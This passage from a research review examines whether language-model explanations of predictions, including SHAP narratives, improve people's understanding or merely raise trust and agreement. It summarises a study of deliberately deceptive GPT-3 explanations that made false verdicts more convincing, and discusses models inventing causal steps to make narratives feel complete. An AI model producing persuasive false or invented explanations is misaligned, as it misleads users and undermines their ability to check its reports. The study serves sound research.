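| Sound but incomplete | a sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | no | no |
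| Unsound but complete | one rule about a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

The researchers counted each participant's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. People with the sound and complete sheets took three of the top four places, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected so much detail to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom.

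The group with sound but incomplete sheets also did badly. Participants who saw the real trees, in either version, voiced about twice as many questions and doubts as the others (7.0 against 3.3 per person). Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness helps understanding more than soundness does. The two groups with complete sheets named more correct features than the other two (5.5 against 4.3 on average) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6 against 6.3). Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because complete sheets gave people more correct facts to repeat. Soundness seems to have helped too, since the group whose sheets were both sound and complete did better than the group whose sheets were only complete.

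The single-rule sheets lowered readers' trust. The three lowest trust scores came from the group that received them, and one member complained that the sheets kept mentioning loudness but never energy. But participants could hardly tell what was wrong. They gave separate ratings for whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the two differed by an average of only 1.5 on a 21-point scale. The group with the unsound but complete sheets even rated them as slightly more sound than complete.

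The study had four or five people in each group, so it can suggest ideas but can't establish them. If the sheets had made no difference, one group or another would still have taken three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The sheets also used charts, lists and a flow diagram instead of fluent prose, and the unsound version simplified the truth without reversing it. Readers may not suspect a narrative that gets the direction of one feature's effect wrong the way they would suspect a rule that cites loudness for song after song.

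### Why a story can seem complete

Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. People are evidently poor at judging whether an explanation leaves something out. *How people detect incomplete explanations* (Korman and Khemlani) tests whether the form of an explanation affects that judgement.

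They asked 51 people, and then another 50, to play teachers and grade students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations were about imaginary things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. These are the average grades:

| Form of the explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
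| Chain: A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Separate causes: A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Separate effects: A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Single link: A causes C | 2.71 | not tested |

The first three forms each contain two statements, yet people found the chain more complete. Korman and Khemlani propose that people can imagine a chain as one sequence of events. Separate causes require two mental pictures, and the explanation doesn't state how they fit together.

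A SHAP table presents features as separate causes, each adding its own amount to the same output. If the theory holds for narratives, an accurate account of the table will tend to feel unfinished. A language model can make it feel more complete by inventing a middle step, for example that the applicant's youth meant she had few debts, and that having few debts made her a good risk. In the first experiment, a chain scored 0.85 points higher than a single link. The XAIstories prompt asks for reasons, which encourages this kind of addition. The resulting story could omit the credit amount altogether, and readers couldn't tell from the story that it was missing.

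Korman and Khemlani also cite a 2017 study in which people judged explanations to be worse the more incomplete they seemed (a correlation of −0.65). Training on readers' ratings could therefore favour invented chains. But no one has tested this with SHAP narratives, and even the chains scored only a little above the middle of the scale.

### Longer texts and misplaced confidence

Length can also make an explanation more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions were academic multiple-choice or short trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the text. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model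 was. Short explanations had a median length of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

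Readers' confidence fell when an explanation included "I am not sure" and rose when it included "I am sure." But the models' ordinary explanations didn't convey how uncertain the models were. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging whether the answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

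*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it came with. Twenty-seven students worked on visual puzzles in three stages and could change their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
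| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation led to a small but statistically significant rise in confidence and did not improve accuracy. Some explanations were heatmaps and others were texts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is not about prose alone.

Explanations can leave people less confident than other kinds of help do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with different aids, and those who read explanations were less confident than those who read retrieved evidence, whether they were right or wrong. Participants' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

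### Which false explanations people notice

The answers in these experiments could be wrong, but nobody had written the explanations to deceive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberately false explanations on 1,192 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

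For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. So readers failed to notice that the reasons were false, and the reasons made the wrong verdicts more persuasive.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation. Those who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead.

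Readers did react to bad logic. Their belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason given did not support the verdict than when it did, though the difference was not significant for true headlines. The reaction to bad logic makes sense because a reader can judge from the text alone whether a reason supports a conclusion, but needs outside information to judge whether the reason is true. Reversing the direction of a feature's effect in a SHAP narrative is an error of fact, and a sentence like "Her age of 22 counted against her" contains no faulty reasoning to notice. An attentive reader has a better chance of noticing a problem in the XAIstories text that mentions "positive signals" after presenting nearly every feature as a concern.

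Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. That comparison is less convincing because honest feedback often confirms what people already think, which leaves less room for change.

Their materials show how easily a false explanation can get past careful people. The research team checked every explanation after a professional fact-checker instructed them. Yet one of the paper's trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The figures above are for news headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

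Readers may also fail to notice that an explanation has little to do with how a model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from the model DeepSeek R1. Some people also saw the reasoning that R1 had written before answering, and others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, people said yes in 83% of cases for V3's argument and 56.5% for R1's reasoning. R1's reasoning may not describe its computation faithfully either, but V3 had no part in producing the answer.

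### Knowing what the model does

Only a few studies test whether readers know more about the model after reading its explanations. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, described earlier, explanations made 28 volunteers much more confident but hardly better at predicting GPT-4's answers.

According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues' research on XAIstories also included an objective test of understanding. People who read SHAP narratives tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the SHAP output itself. But they were no more or less likely to agree with the model's decisions, so what they learned about the model seems to have made little difference to their own judgement.

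Lukassen and colleagues found no such benefit for their electricity forecasts. Their readers were language models, which did two tasks besides those described in the section on fluency. They had to predict how a forecast would change if one of its inputs changed, and to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new case that had no explanation. Explanations did not improve accuracy on either task, but these readers already had the figures that the explanations put into words.

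### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explanations lead to better decisions about loans. In the experiment, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They saw 11 features of each applicant and made a first decision, then received advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time and decided again.

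One group received only the advice. A second could also use a dashboard to explore explanations, including SHAP charts. Three more groups got the same explanations, each through a different chatbot. The first chatbot used buttons and fixed replies, the second also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision, and the third used GPT-4 to answer free-text questions. The last column of the table covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

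| Help with the advice | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chatbot that used participants' reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

All the interfaces made people follow the AI more often, including when they had been right to disagree. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and each group averaged below the 70% it would have scored by always following the AI.

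The GPT-4 group gave up correct answers most often, and significantly more often than the dashboard group. But it did not differ significantly from the groups with simpler chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that fluent, flexible prose caused this. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study.

Their abstract reports that chatbots gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did, but their own test found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood it. The only objective measure compared the three features each participant considered most important for the decision with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this than the other three groups with explanations. The measure is imperfect because it records what participants based their own decisions on, and a person can understand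 a model and still prefer other criteria. Even so, people in the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI 89% of the time while choosing features that matched the SHAP ranking less closely.

Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern without a chatbot. Their 320 participants each judged 20 cases about incomes or students' results, and saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations increased agreement less than neutral ones, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing.

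An explanation can make people agree with an AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases with two possible answers. An explanation raises the share of its correct answers that people accept by 5 percentage points, and the share of its wrong answers that they accept by 12. People then make 3.5 more correct decisions in the cases where the AI is right and 3.6 fewer where it is wrong. Their average accuracy over all cases barely changes, so the explanation would appear to have no effect.

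The same problem arises when explanations favour one answer. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, 693 people judged whether texts came from a person or an AI. In a pilot, explanations from some training methods had seemed to push readers towards "person", which would make them more accurate on half of the texts and less accurate on the rest, so the study allowed for this in its analysis.

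### When explanations help people decide

Cohen and colleagues found in another experiment that explanations improved decisions. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Accepted a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
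|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones. The students who received them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Each group had only 20 students, but the gain of 24 percentage points was large and statistically significant. On visual puzzles, however, a separate group of students with explanations from a language model corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers.

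Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, although the two experiments also used different models. Another likely reason is that the students could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the step that fails. An applicant can't check a SHAP narrative this way. Unlike SHAP narratives, the LSAT explanations were also meant to show that an answer was right, not how the model had reached it.

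Another way to help readers is to give them arguments for and against an answer. Palod and colleagues had groups of 25 people judge eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group read an argument supporting each answer, and another read arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
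| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while the other texts persuaded without informing. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. The summary, like the two-sided arguments, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the two-sided arguments, so they are worth testing on more people.

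The positive and negative scores in a SHAP table provide material for such a text. Readers could also receive the table, but not all of them would use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI system and could open the documents behind its answers. Those who felt they relied less on the AI were more likely to use the documents, while those who felt they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. If loan applicants behave the same way, those more inclined to trust a narrative will be less likely to check it against the table.
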